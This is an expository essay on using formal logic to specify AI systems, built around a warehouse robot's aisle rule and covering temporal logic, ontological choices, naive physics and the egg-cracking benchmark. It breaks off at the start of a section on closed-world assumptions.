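# Formal logic as a specification language for AI systems: what it makes designers state and where it fails

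## What it means to specify an AI system in logic

A specification is a statement of what a system must do or know, separate from the program that implements it. Most engineers write specifications in prose, but some use formal logic, a family of artificial languages whose rules determine which strings of symbols are sentences, when a sentence is true, and what follows from it. Researchers in artificial intelligence began using logic in the late 1950s to write down what a machine should know about everyday matters. Computer scientists later also used it to state what a program may and may not do while it runs.

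Take a warehouse where a robot fetches pallets from aisles in which people also work. Its operator lays down one rule: the robot never enters an aisle that contains a person. In first-order logic, the standard language for objects and the relations between them, the aisle rule becomes

∀a,t (Enters(robot,a,t) → ¬∃p (Person(p) ∧ In(p,a,t)))

In words, for every a and t, if the robot enters a at time t, then no person is in a at time t.

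### Symbols and interpretations

The logical symbols ∀ ("for all"), ∃ ("there exists"), → ("if… then"), ¬ ("not") and ∧ ("and") mean the same in a formula about warehouses as in one about prime numbers. Robot, Enters, Person and In are non-logical symbols, so the designer has to supply their meaning. Ernest Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, compares logical symbols to the reserved words of a programming language and non-logical symbols to the names a programmer makes up. A non-logical symbol can be a constant, which names one thing (robot), a predicate, which stands for a property or relation (Person, In, Enters), or a function, which maps one thing to another, as "the shelf of" maps a pallet to its shelf. The aisle rule has no functions. The English names only help the reader, and every inference would still hold if Person were replaced by Q7 throughout.

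An interpretation assigns objects and relations to the non-logical symbols, and the rule is true or false only under an interpretation. Suppose the robot enters aisle 4 at time 2 and a worker named Ana walks into the same aisle at time 3. The rule is true because nobody was in the aisle when the robot entered, but Ana and the robot now share the aisle, which the operator may not want. The English sentence has the same gap because it also uses the verb "enters", but people tend to miss it until somebody asks whether the sentence is true of a specific case.

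The rule is also true if the robot sits on its charger all day, because an "if… then" rule can't be broken when its "if" condition is never met. It can also be true under an interpretation in which Person refers to pallets, since nothing in the formula rules that out. In *How To Frame It*, lecture notes on applied logic, Jon Doyle (1986) makes looking for unwanted interpretations a regular step in writing a formal theory, and gives trivial interpretations as his first example.

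### Entailment and proof

Sentences that a designer puts forward as true are axioms. Logicians call an interpretation that makes all the axioms true a "model", a word that Davis describes as "treacherous" because the people who build knowledge bases use it in several other senses, to which one can add the machine-learning sense. A sentence is entailed by the axioms if it is true in every interpretation that makes the axioms true. Let the axioms be the aisle rule and two facts, Person(ana) and In(ana,aisle4,noon). They entail ¬Enters(robot,aisle4,noon), and a short proof gets there:

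1. Put aisle4 for a and noon for t in the rule. If the robot enters aisle 4 at noon, there is no person in aisle 4 at noon.
2. From the two facts about Ana, conclude that there is a person in aisle 4 at noon.
3. The second half of the conditional in step 1 is therefore false, so its first half is false as well. The robot does not enter aisle 4 at noon.

About aisle 5 nothing follows in either direction. The rule prohibits entry under one condition and never grants it.

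Suppose the robot still enters aisle 4 at noon. The axioms are then false of that warehouse. They need correcting if they were meant to describe how the robot behaves, but if they were meant as a specification, the robot needs correcting. The sentences have the same logical meaning in both roles, so the people who use them have to keep track of which role they intend.

Entailment concerns all interpretations at once, usually infinitely many, so nobody can check it by going through them. Proof replaces the inspection with rules for manipulating symbols. For first-order logic in general the replacement works only in one direction: Davis explains that there are algorithms that will eventually confirm any conclusion that does follow, with no computable limit on how long they take, but that may run for ever on a conclusion that does not. The aisle rule happens to escape this. It is equivalent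 to

∀a,t,p ((Person(p) ∧ In(p,a,t)) → ¬Enters(robot,a,t))

where every quantifier is a "for all" at the front and no function symbol occurs. Davis lists theories made up of such sentences as fully decidable, which means that some algorithm always halts with the right answer. A designer who adds a function taking each moment to the next has already left that class.

### Specifying in logic and building out of logic

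One warehouse robot might store these sentences and run a theorem prover before every move. Another might have a light beam across the mouth of each aisle, wired to a relay that cuts the motor. A third might run a neural network trained on camera footage, with no explicit rules. The operator can hold all three to the same aisle rule. Doyle states that a designer who uses logic to specify an agent's behaviour is not committed to using logical languages or logical operations inside the agent. He also denies that logic is a theory of thinking, even of ideal thinking. On his view, reasoning is an activity, while logic deals with expression, meaning and entailment.

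Davis distinguishes three claims, of different strengths, that researchers may be making when they propose a logical theory for an AI system. The strongest, at the implementational level, is that a general-purpose theorem prover running over the theory's sentences does a substantial part of the system's work. Davis adds that people have built successful systems this way, though it is far from the dominant approach. A weaker claim is that the program has data structures corresponding to the theory's concepts, such as Person and In, and uses them much as the theory does, though it may compute with a Bayesian network or by analogy instead of deduction. The weakest claim, at what Allen Newell called the knowledge level, is that the theory describes what the system knows about its task and how that knowledge bears on the task, leaving open how the system stores the knowledge and how it reasons.

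Davis illustrates the weakest claim with the Runge–Kutta method, a standard way to solve differential equations numerically. A logician can axiomatise the real numbers and define the derivative. A program that runs Runge–Kutta contains none of those axioms and few of the concepts, but its designers wrote it with the theory in mind and can use it to prove the program correct.

A specification needs only this weakest claim, so it can apply to a relay or a neural network. But somebody has to connect the formula to the machine. For Runge–Kutta, a proof can do this because the program is itself a piece of mathematics. It is much harder for a trained network because, as Davis observes, only occasionally can anyone match a single parameter or cell to an intelligible feature of the world. The third robot, for example, probably has no single part that corresponds to Person.

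John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wanted logic to help people understand reasoning problems as well as specify systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003, revised 2024), he thought a logical formalization would do this even if the finished program proved no theorems, because nobody could implement reasoning about a domain without a logical account of it. The encyclopedia calls this last claim controversial and gives machine learning as a counterexample. The claim looks hard to defend now that language models give sensible directions to airports without anyone first writing down axioms about airports. The claim that formalization helps people understand a problem is easier to defend. Doyle, adapting a remark by the mathematician Richard Hamming, writes that "the purpose of formalization is insight, not axioms", and finding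 the gap in the verb "enters" is a small example of such insight.

### What a system knows

In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), McCarthy proposed the "advice taker", a program that would solve problems by manipulating sentences, and used getting to the airport as an example. A man is sitting at his desk at home, his car is also at home, and he wants to be at the airport. The premises include at(I,desk), at(desk,home), at(car,home), at(home,county) and at(airport,county), along with the statements that home is walkable and the county is drivable. Under one rule, if two places lie within a walkable area and the man is at the first, he can walk to the second, so he can walk from the desk to the car. A similar rule for driving requires him to be at the car, which follows from the premise that whoever has gone to a place is at that place. The program combines the two steps to deduce that walking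 to the car and then driving brings about at(I,airport). Since the premises also include want(at(I,airport)), it deduces do(go(desk,car,walking)), and this deduction triggers the action.

McCarthy expected any machine that was competent at finding its way around to have nearly all of these premises in memory already. Only the goal and the man's current position were specific to the occasion. He also expected that people could improve the program's behaviour just by telling it things, without knowing much about how it worked. Thirty years later, in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* (1990), he attributed this to modularity, since whoever supplies a fact need not understand how the receiver works or what it will use the fact for. He conceded in the same paper that the advice taker was still far from realizable. The advice taker was a proposal at the implementational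 level, but its list of premises is useful even without the program because it states explicitly what anything that finds its way to the airport has to get right.

### What a system does over time

The aisle rule is a different type of rule, a constraint on behaviour that must hold for as long as the robot runs. Computer scientists now mostly express such constraints in the logic that Amir Pnueli developed in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Earlier work on correctness had dealt with programs that begin, compute a result and stop, whereas an operating system is supposed to keep running. Pnueli described a system by its possible states, its starting states, and a relation that links each state to the states that may come next. An execution is a sequence of states that respects this relation. He reduced most of what people mean by correctness to two properties, invariance (something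 is true in every state of every execution) and eventuality (whenever one situation arises, another eventually follows).

Temporal logic has operators for both. G, read "always", puts a sentence in force at the present moment and every later one. F, read "eventually", requires it at some moment from now on. With "always", the aisle rule needs no variable for time:

G ∀a (Enters(robot,a) → ¬∃p (Person(p) ∧ In(p,a)))

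Enters and In no longer need a time argument, because they now describe the current moment and G applies the description to every moment from now on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*, a temporal formula describes time from the standpoint of the present, while a first-order formula describes the whole of time from outside. Most sentences of either kind can be translated into the other, as Davis notes, but the temporal version is usually closer to English. If the warehouse has a fixed list of aisles, the designer can also drop the quantifiers and write one clause for each aisle, such as G(enter4 → ¬occupied4). The result is in linear temporal logic, or LTL, which is decidable.

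Pnueli used induction to show that an "always" property holds. The property must hold in every starting state, and no permitted step may lead from a state where it holds to one where it fails. For the warehouse, the permitted steps must include people's actions.

A robot that never leaves its charger satisfies the aisle rule, so the operator also needs a rule such as G(ordered → F delivered), which means that whenever somebody orders a pallet, the robot eventually delivers it. Computer scientists call the aisle rule a safety property and the delivery rule a liveness property. An inspector can find in a log the minute when the robot broke the aisle rule, but can't establish from any finite log that it broke the delivery rule, because the pallet might still arrive later. An operator who wants the pallet by five o'clock needs a notation that includes numbers, and Pnueli deliberately left such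 quantitative questions aside.

The remaining operators of LTL are X ("at the next moment") and U ("until"). In the standard definition, φ U ψ is true only if ψ becomes true at some point, which a designer translating too quickly from English can miss. For example, translating "The robot stays out of aisle 4 until the aisle is clear" as ¬enter4 U clear4 adds the requirement that aisle 4 eventually become clear, which depends on the people in it.

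### From the advice taker to language-model agents

McCarthy's and Pnueli's lines of work are closer than their subjects suggest. Pnueli remarked that his notion of a system covered programs that manipulate physical objects, including those that drive robots, and he presented his paper as partly a technical pursuit of ideas that McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had put forward in 1969. His definition also covers the controller of a vehicle, if one describes the vehicle's motion in discrete steps. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who had devised his own method for proving that one event leads to another, recalls in *Temporal Logic* that he thought the subject was one more useless formalism but went to a Stanford seminar on it anyway. In AI, researchers in cognitive robotics applied logical theories of action, time and knowledge to the high-level control of robots, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's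 article on logic-based AI lists online robot planning and execution among the areas where formalization has succeeded on a smaller scale.

Over the same decades logic lost its central place in AI. Davis thinks that philosophical and technical critiques of the programme had little to do with the decline. He attributes it to the success of machine learning from large bodies of data, which the best-known critics, Marvin Minsky and Drew McDermott, neither foresaw nor welcomed. If he is right, logic lost ground as a way to build systems, and the case for writing specifications in it is roughly unchanged. Vaishak Belle's *On the relevance of logic for AI*, a defence of the field against its detractors on social media, lists automated planning, databases and verification among the areas that still rest on propositional and first-order logic. It also mentions work that uses temporal formulas to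 train reinforcement-learning agents whose neural networks contain no formulas.

The newest users of logical specifications build agents from large language models. These agents send messages, call software tools and change files on someone's behalf. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes temporal logic as the dominant specification language for verifying them. It covers Agent-C, a system from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), in which a developer writes constraints on the order of events in a small special-purpose language. Agent-C translates the constraints into first-order formulas and enforces them while the agent runs by restricting what the language model can generate. In their own evaluation, Agent-C's developers report 100% conformance and no harm across several benchmarks. Full conformance is roughly what one would expect from software that blocks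 non-conforming output before it takes effect. The absence of harm depends on whether the constraints covered the harms that the benchmarks tested for.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* also raises the problem that standard temporal logic assumes a system either satisfies a property or does not. A language model may respond differently to the same request, so its safety is a matter of probability. An external filter partly avoids this problem because it can classify each action as permitted or not, even when the model's compliance cannot be guaranteed. However, it can do this only for actions it recognises as falling under the constraint.

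### What the aisle rule leaves open

McCarthy pointed out in 1990 that people choose a theory's predicates before they write its first axiom, and that they do this in ordinary language. Nothing in the formula d = ½gt² identifies d as the distance that a body falls. The aisle rule also leaves open whether a worker on a ladder who leans across from the next aisle is In this one, whether the open space at the end of the shelving is part of an aisle, and whether a driver shut inside a forklift counts as a Person.

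Supplying the facts is a separate problem. The axioms place Ana in aisle 4 and don't mention aisle 5, so a robot that enters aisle 5 based on them is assuming that the list of people is complete, which no axiom states. The rule also refers to people and aisles, while the robot has camera images and laser readings. Before entering an aisle, it has to determine from this data whether anyone is there.

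## Choosing the objects, relations and notion of time

Logic does not determine whether a worker who leans into an aisle counts as In it, because that depends on what In means. Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, wrote in 1986 that logic is "strong on formalism but weak on concepts". His reason was that a valid sentence is, by definition, true in every interpretation, so it carries no information about the actual world. The designer has to get the concepts, and the sentences that use them, from outside logic.

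According to Kowalski, logic helps once a first draft exists. Deduction reveals the draft's consequences, and each proof shows which assumptions it used. For example, the proof that the robot stays out of aisle 4 uses Person(ana) as a premise, so a designer who reads it can ask where the warehouse's records would get that fact, and whether they would also record a forklift driver as a person.

Kowalski also thought that knowledge matters more than logic. His evidence came from planning programs written in logic. Their performance depended more on whether their description of the world suited the task than on the logical notation.

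### What a designer takes to exist

W. V. O. Quine's "On What There Is" (1948) argues that anyone who accepts a theory must accept the existence of whatever has to be among the values of its variables for the theory to be true. Philosophers call this the theory's ontological commitment. The aisle rule commits the operator to very little, because it is true of an empty shed. The fact In(ana,aisle4,noon) commits the operator to much more, because it entails that there is a person p, an aisle a and a moment t such that In(p,a,t). The version with the temporal operator G is shorter and has no variable for moments, but it can't be used to compare how long the robot waited at two aisles, because that requires referring to stretches of time.

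Designers face the same choice with kinds of things. Kowalski shows two ways to write a hierarchy, which for the warehouse would be Driver(x) → Person(x) and Isa(driver, person). In the second, driver and person are objects, so variables can range over them. The operator can then write one rule about every protected kind and later protect guide dogs by adding a single fact. However, the second form needs an extra axiom to make Isa transitive, whereas the conditionals chain together without one.

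The extra axiom can also lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose a designer records that person is a protected kind by writing Isa(person,protected_kind). From Isa(ana,person) and transitivity, it follows that Ana is a protected kind. This exposes the designer's mistake, which was to use one symbol both for belonging to a kind and for being a narrower kind.

### An act as a relation or as an object

The obvious way to formalize "John gives Mary the book" is with a single relation, Gives(john,mary,book). The alternative that Kowalski discusses comes from semantic networks, diagrams in which labelled arrows connect nodes. It treats the giving itself as an object, e1, and attaches the participants to it:

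Act(e1,gives), Actor(e1,john), Object(e1,book), Recipient(e1,mary)

The two versions differ mainly in what the designer can add later. To say that John gave Mary the book on Tuesday, the designer has to give the relation a fourth place, then either rewrite every sentence that uses the three-place version or keep both and write an axiom to connect them. With events, the designer only has to add Time(e1,tuesday), and everything that followed before still follows. If John then borrows the book back and gives it to her again, Gives(john,mary,book) can't be true twice, but the designer can call the second giving e2 and count the two. The designer can also state that one event caused another, which is hard without events to refer to.

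The single relation also ensures that every Gives fact has a giver, a receiver and a thing given, because the predicate has three places to fill. With a list of roles, the designer must write axioms to rule out an act of giving with no recipient or with two actors. The single relation is less work when all acts of a type have the same few participants and nobody needs to know when or how they happened.

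Kowalski's case for events gets stronger with several verbs. Roger Schank's theory of conceptual dependency reduces the meaning of many verbs to a few primitive acts. Giving and taking are both transfers of possession, and they differ in whether the actor is the donor or the recipient. Kowalski writes the reduction as rules, which in the notation used here include:

Act(e,giving) → Act(e,transfer)
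(Act(e,giving) ∧ Actor(e,x)) → Donor(e,x)
(Act(e,taking) ∧ Actor(e,x)) → Recipient(e,x)

Kowalski then needs only one rule about results, which says that after a transfer the recipient possesses the object for some period starting with the event. The rule applies to both giving and taking. Schank had explained the reduction in English and programmed it in LISP, but Kowalski complained that the program could use the knowledge in only one way, which its author had to foresee. The logical rules can be used to answer questions in any direction, though he admits that they may need stronger proof procedures than were available, and that a straightforward Prolog program made from them can loop for ever.

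Enters(robot,a,t) is also a single relation. This is enough until the operator wants to allow slow entry into an occupied aisle when a supervisor has ordered it. The rule must then refer to the speed of the entry and the person who ordered it, and it is easier to write if the entry is an object.

### Which "in"

Davis lists four uses of "in": soup in a bowl, Boise in Idaho, a reflection in a mirror and a crack in a bowl. Suppose a designer covers the first and last with one predicate In and adds the sensible axiom that whatever is in a bowl falls out when the bowl is turned over. The axiom correctly implies that the soup falls out, but it also wrongly implies that the crack does. Boise is in Idaho because one region of the map lies inside another, so turning things over is irrelevant.

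By Davis's standard, a theory that takes In straight from English does not have well-defined symbols. A theory partly meets the standard if it separates the senses of In into In1, In2 and so on without defining them geometrically, and fully meets it if it defines each one in terms of regions of space. Separating the senses can take a long time. Patrick Hayes, a pioneer of logical AI, spent two hours debating whether a picture on the wall of a room is in the room.

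The designer must also decide whether the crack is itself an object. Cracked(bowl) mentions only the bowl. The sentence ∃x (Crack(x) ∧ In(x,bowl)) treats cracks as objects too, which lets the designer state that there are two or that one has grown. Cabalar and Santos, in *Formalising the Fisherman's Folly puzzle*, include holes and strings among their objects because the puzzle consists of moving such things around each other.

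For the aisle rule, let region(a) be the space that belongs to aisle a, and body(p,t) the space that person p fills at time t. There are at least two candidates for In:

In1(p,a,t): all of body(p,t) lies within region(a)
In2(p,a,t): some of body(p,t) lies within region(a)

Ana stands in aisle 5 and reaches through the shelving into aisle 4. Under In1 she is in neither aisle, because neither contains all of her, so the aisle rule allows the robot into both, including the one she is standing in. Under In2 she is in both, so the robot must keep out of both. The operator will presumably want In2.

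That choice can upset sentences elsewhere. Whoever wrote the software for tracking staff may have added the axiom that nobody is in two aisles at once:

∀p,a,b,t ((In(p,a,t) ∧ In(p,b,t)) → a = b)

When In means In2, Ana's reach entails aisle4 = aisle5. This isn't a contradiction, because two names can refer to the same thing in first-order logic. It proves that what everyone took to be two aisles is one. If the designer has also written aisle4 ≠ aisle5, the axioms are inconsistent and every sentence follows from them.

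McCarthy (1986), in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, defends giving ordinary words technical senses in this way. He treats the English word as a reminder and says the symbol can safely lack some of the word's connotations, provided that nobody reintroduces them later without changing the axioms. The tracking software contains the error he warns against, because its axiom is plausible for "in" as people use the word about someone walking around, but false of In2.

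### Instants, steps and branching futures

The t in the aisle rule also needs a decision. A robot takes a second or two to enter an aisle, from the moment its front bumper crosses the line until its rear wheels do. If Enters is true only at the later moment, the robot may already be beside somebody when the rule first applies to it. One remedy is to drop the act of entering and compare states:

∀a,t (In2(robot,a,t) → ¬∃p (Person(p) ∧ In2(p,a,t)))

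This rules out the case where Ana walks in after the robot has entered. It also means Ana can now make the rule false by herself.

Pnueli's temporal logic treats time as a sequence of steps, and the designer must decide how long each step lasts. If steps last one second, a person who darts across an aisle in 0.6 seconds may not appear in any state. The formula is then true of the recorded sequence even if the robot was in the aisle at that moment. Making t a real number avoids this, but then there is no next moment for the operator X to refer to. Davis combines continuous time with Euclidean space in a theory of carrying objects in boxes.

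Researchers who formalize action have mostly used two other arrangements. In the situation calculus, which goes back to McCarthy, a situation is a snapshot of the world, and each possible action leads from one situation to another. Time branches, so a designer can compare what would happen if the robot entered with what would happen if it waited. The event calculus, which Kowalski developed with Marek Sergot from the idea of events as objects, normally puts events along a single line of time. Its basic predicates express that an event happens at a time, that an event makes a fluent (a property or relation that can change over time) start or stop holding, and that a fluent holds at a time. Shanahan's *The Event Calculus Explained* applies a version of it to actions that overlap and quantities that change continuously.

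Kowalski objected to choosing a special logic, such as temporal logic, for each application. The designer must first analyse the application, then pick a logic with the right concepts built in. If the analysis was wrong, or if the operator later wants to express probability or obligation too, somebody has to translate the whole specification into another logic. Kowalski preferred to use first-order logic throughout and represent times, events and the rest as objects. Doyle took the opposite view in the same year, because he thought first-order logic builds in too little for many interesting subjects and that evidence was growing against Quine's claim that nobody needs more.

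Kowalski's argument is weaker for rules like the aisle rule. A controller with a fixed list of aisles and a few "always" and "eventually" requirements may never need the richer language, and using temporal logic instead provides a decision procedure. But his warning applies once the operator adds speeds, supervisors and degrees of certainty.

### Doyle's procedure

Doyle's lecture notes set out how to arrive at such choices. He divides the work into formulation, an informal stage in which people argue about how to conceive of the subject, and formalization, which requires mathematically exact concepts. The same eight steps serve for both:

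1. Choose concepts, axioms, rules of reasoning and an intended interpretation.
2. Check that the language can express everything obvious about the subject.
3. Check that the axioms capture the obvious truths and lead to no false or unwanted conclusions.
4. Look for unwanted interpretations, and for conflicts between the axioms and the intended one.
5. Simplify the concepts and axioms.
6. Separate parts of the subject that hardly depend on each other.
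7. Generalize the theory to cover more ground.
8. Find out whether a computer can reason with it efficiently.

The designer returns to the first step after any failure or improvement. This process has no fixed end, so the designer stops when the theory is good enough for its purpose. Doyle warns against worrying about the eighth step too early, because a theory that runs well may still describe the wrong thing.

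The trouble with Ana's reach came up at the third step. For the fourth, take two axioms about stacks of pallets:

∀x ¬On(x,x)
∀x (Pallet(x) → (On(x,floor) ∨ ∃y (Pallet(y) ∧ On(x,y))))

A warehouse specification might include the axioms that no pallet rests on itself and that every pallet rests on the floor or on another pallet. Both are true of any real warehouse, but they are also true of two pallets in mid-air, each resting on the other. A program that searches for an arrangement with a clear floor could return this one, and it would be correct according to the axioms.

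An axiom that no two pallets rest on each other still permits a ring of three, each resting on the next. A designer can exclude all rings by introducing a relation Above and stating that it holds whenever On does, that it is transitive, and that nothing is above itself. These axioms still permit a stack that goes down for ever, in which every pallet has another beneath it and none touches the floor. If stacks may have any finite height, no further first-order axiom can exclude this endless stack. The reason is close to a result that Doyle mentions: first-order axioms that permit arbitrarily large finite interpretations also permit infinite ones.

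But a warehouse's ceiling limits how high pallets can be stacked. If the operator never stacks more than five, the designer can write that there are no pallets x1 to x6 such that x1 is on x2, x2 is on x3 and so on up to x6. This rules out both the endless stack and the rings, since following a ring, repeating pallets if necessary, also gives a chain of six. The designer no longer needs the relation "above". By looking for unwanted interpretations, the designer has found a fact about the warehouse that was missing from the axioms, and a simpler theory.

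Doyle doesn't want every theory to have a single interpretation. Logicians call a theory categorical if all its interpretations have the same structure, which is desirable if the theory describes one particular thing. The pallet axioms should be true of every warehouse the operator might build, so they should have many interpretations, but none with floating pallets.

He takes two tests of a finished theory from the logician Michael Beeson. A theory is adequate if it can represent every concept, argument and result of the informal subject. It is faithful if each of its basic concepts and axioms corresponds to something in the informal subject. The version of the aisle rule that uses region and body may be adequate, but it isn't faithful, because shift managers don't think of Ana as a set of points.

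Doyle allows that fidelity to intuitions may be a mistake, because they can contradict each other. Suppose the staff say that Ana isn't in aisle 4 when she reaches into it, that the robot only has to wait for people who are in an aisle, and that it certainly has to wait for Ana. No consistent theory includes all three statements. Replacing their "in" with In2 overrules the first, and the staff might well welcome the change.

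### Adequate for whom

Davis quotes three senses of adequacy that McCarthy and Hayes distinguished in 1969. A representation is metaphysically adequate if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts that interest the designer. Their example is a description of the world as one giant quantum-mechanical wave function. A representation is epistemically adequate if a person or machine can use it in practice to represent the facts they actually have. It is heuristically adequate if its language can express the reasoning somebody goes through to solve the problem.

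Sets of points are metaphysically adequate for Ana, once we decide whether her hat counts as part of her. They do less well on the second test, because a robot at the mouth of an aisle never has the exact set of points she fills. It may have a glimpse of a sleeve, or a record that something crossed the light beam and hasn't come back. An epistemically adequate vocabulary must be able to state these partial facts and connect them to In2. The third test is stricter still. If the robot's planner avoids aisle 4 around the change of shift because it is usually busy then, the language must be able to express that rule of thumb and how it bears on a plan.

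### Hayes's naive physics

Hayes wanted to settle such questions for the whole of everyday physics. His "Naive Physics Manifesto" of 1978 called on AI researchers to stop formalizing toy worlds and write down what ordinary people know about things such as liquids, containers, support and movement. He wanted the theory to cover the full range of everyday phenomena in reasonable detail, within a common formal framework, and with many facts about each concept. The many facts were meant to rule out unwanted interpretations. When a symbol occurs in only two axioms, as On did above, many unintended interpretations satisfy them, and each further axiom that connects the symbol with others leaves fewer.

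Hayes wanted nobody to write a program until the theory was largely complete. He feared that the small compromises needed to make a program run would distort the theory, and that people would then take a working program as evidence that its knowledge was right. He suggested that a committee divide the subject, with each member responsible for a cluster of closely connected concepts, but the committee never met.

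His main proposal about time was the history, a piece of space-time that follows one object or process through the places it occupies. A situation, by contrast, is a snapshot of everything at one moment. Ana's morning in the warehouse is one history, and the robot's is another. If the two histories never touch, the designer doesn't have to state how Ana and the robot affect each other.

McCarthy wrote that basing Hayes's entire formalism on "space time tubes" needlessly encumbers most common-sense reasoning about physics. A person reasoning about everyday things has no clear boundary between the phenomenon and the rest of the world, no measurements, no precise theory of the case, and no way to do the calculations even with the data. He gives the example of finding the height of a building by dropping a barometer from the top and timing its fall. The formula s = ½gt² gives the height from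 the time, but a person needs common sense to select the formula and work out which interval on the watch to put into it. He therefore called Hayes's framework epistemologically inadequate, meaning that it failed the second of the tests he and Hayes had written together.

His charge is probably too strong. An operator who knows only that Ana went into aisle 4 at some point this morning can still say, in Hayes's terms, that some part of Ana's history lies within the aisle's. This is roundabout, so the complaint about encumbrance stands, but the language can express partial knowledge. McCarthy also conceded that he had no general framework to offer instead, and expected an adequate one to take years and "a touch of genius". He was replying to Drew McDermott, who had by then turned against Hayes's programme and most other uses of logic in AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that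 McCarthy's own plan to formalize common sense has persisted, mostly within knowledge representation.

### Cracking an egg

In the late 1990s researchers set themselves harder problems than stacking blocks. Miller and Morgenstern's *Problem Page* collects challenge problems in common-sense reasoning. The best known, which Davis contributed in 1997, is to characterize the following events formally. A cook knocks a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl so that the shell cracks in half. He holds the egg over the bowl and pulls the halves apart with his fingers. The contents fall gently into the bowl with the yolk unbroken, and he is left with half a shell in each hand.

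Davis attached a list of variants. What happens if the cook brings the egg down very fast, or very slowly? What if he lays it in the bowl and presses steadily? What if he tries to peel the cracked raw egg as though it were boiled? What if the bowl is made of loose-leaf paper or soft clay, or is smaller than the egg, or upside down? What if he uses a hard-boiled egg, a coconut or an M&M?

The variants are there because it is easy to write axioms that yield one known result. Miller and Morgenstern ask that a solution handle a wide range of variants and that its core be useful for other problems. McCarthy calls the first requirement elaboration tolerance. A formalization has it to the extent that people can add detail to the story without rebuilding the axioms. Davis suggested that very few of the problems on the page could be solved without considerable simplification. He named two that he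 thought could be, neither of which was egg cracking.

Three researchers attempted it anyway, all using action calculi, the family of logics that includes the situation calculus and the event calculus. Vladimir Lifschitz presented a formalization in 1998. Leora Morgenstern published hers, which she called "mid-sized", in a 52-page journal article in 2001, and Murray Shanahan published his in a 25-page one in 2004. In *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*, Shanahan chose the event calculus and presented the work as in the spirit of Hayes. He complained that most logic-based AI research invents new logics and studies their properties, with little effort to show that they can formalize anything. He also asked how a robot's interactions with the world might give the symbols their meaning.

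A much cruder axiom than any of theirs is enough to show what the variants do to a vocabulary. In the event calculus, a designer might begin with

(Brittle(x) ∧ Hard(y)) → Initiates(hit(x,y),cracked(x),t)

One possible axiom is that a brittle thing cracks if it hits a hard thing. The paper bowl causes no difficulty, since paper isn't hard. The coconut is a problem because whether it cracks depends on its strength relative to the bowl's, and the yes-or-no properties Brittle and Hard can't express that comparison. The axiom doesn't apply to the cook who presses steadily, because nothing is hit, so the designer needs to represent a process that builds up over time. The upside-down bowl doesn't affect the cracking, but the contents no longer end up in the bowl, and to account for that the theory needs the bowl's shape and the direction in which things fall.

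In the variant where the cook hits the egg slowly, a designer who treats each hit as an object can add its speed without changing any existing sentence, just as Tuesday was added to the giving of the book. But the old axiom still entails that the egg cracks, however gently the cook taps it. Treating events as objects therefore makes it easy to add facts, but doesn't help when an added fact is an exception to a rule the designer has already written.

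### Simulating the egg instead

In *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems*, Johnston and Williams (2007) argue that logic is the wrong tool for this problem. They cite Morgenstern's own remark that it is hard to describe in logic how a liquid flows from an egg into a bowl. In a simulation, the flow follows from the laws of motion. Their system, Slick, represents an egg as 60 particles connected by 90 joins. Each particle has properties such as position, mass and temperature, and each join has properties including a stiffness and a length at which it snaps. Time is a series of instants separated by a short, constant interval. At each instant, the program recalculates the positions using rules for effects such as persistence, momentum and gravity.

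The simulated egg can crack without anyone defining a crack. When it hits a table, joins along its side snap, and the break spreads around the shell. The designer adds the label "cracked" afterwards to any object with at least one broken join. Speed, force and the position of the bowl are starting conditions, so changing them requires no new rules. Coconuts and clay bowls need different settings for stiffness and breaking point. If the bowl is too small, the contents overflow, even without a rule about fullness. The user can make a chocolate egg by giving the shell the properties of chocolate and deleting the yolk and white. Rotting and cooking need additional rules, but the existing ones can stay as they are.

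This is a good record on variants, though the comparison with logic is informal. Johnston and Williams estimate from their own experience that building an equally rich theory in an action calculus is orders of magnitude harder. They ran no formal experiment and don't apply the three logical solutions to the listed variants. They found that the most tedious part of the work was adjusting the parameters until the shell broke at a suitable height.

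They also count being able to validate the system by watching it as an advantage. Their printed rules for persistence, momentum and gravity give some reason for caution. At each instant a particle repeats its previous displacement and then drops by a further ½g(Δt)², where Δt is the interval. Over n intervals that adds up to ¼g(Δt)²n(n+1), so after many intervals the particle has fallen only about half as far as the formula for falling bodies requires. The eggs may well have looked right on the screen, since the designers set the breaking points by eye. Anyone can find the discrepancy with a few lines of algebra because the rules are printed, which is an argument for writing such rules down.

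A more serious limitation for specification is that a simulation run starts from particular numbers and shows only what happens in that case. When a value is uncertain, Slick can split the run and follow each possibility, but somebody has to list them. "However the cook holds it, an egg dropped from this height breaks" covers infinitely many cases, and so does the aisle rule. McCarthy's reasoner also lacks measurements, so it would have to invent a stiffness for the bowl before starting a simulation.

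Johnston and Williams still use symbols. Slick's database connects names such as "egg" and "shell" to sets of particles, and they suggest that a theorem prover could call the simulator to find out whether an egg cracks under a given force. In his 1986 notes, McCarthy bet that anyone who devised a rival formalism for general common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic. Slick reintroduces names and predicates, and the suggested theorem prover would handle "for all".

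Other researchers kept using logic but worked on smaller problems. Davis (2010), in *Pouring Liquids*, returned to liquids, one of Hayes's own topics, with a first-order theory of how they behave around slowly moving solid objects. The theory can justify the conclusion that someone can pour liquid from one container into another, using only qualitative information about the containers' shapes and motions. His theory of carrying things in a box does reasonably well on elaboration tolerance, since much of the same knowledge applies to boxes with lids, boxes with small holes and trays.

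*Radically Incomplete Reasoning about Containers* leaves out still more detail. One of its conditions is that only the agent moves when nobody is handling an object and nothing is falling. This is false of the real world, where a ball can keep rolling after someone lets go of it. The axioms can still be true in an interpretation where every object obeys Newton's laws, provided the agent never moves anything in a way that would violate the axioms.

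## Stating what does not change and what is presumed complete

Suppose the warehouse's records for noon consist of four facts:

Person(ana), Person(ben), In(ana,aisle4,noon), In(ben,aisle4,noon)

Most people would conclude that there are two people in aisle 4 and nobody in aisle 5. Neither conclusion follows in first-order logic unless the designer also states assumptions that readers of such a list take for granted.

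### Names, people and missing facts

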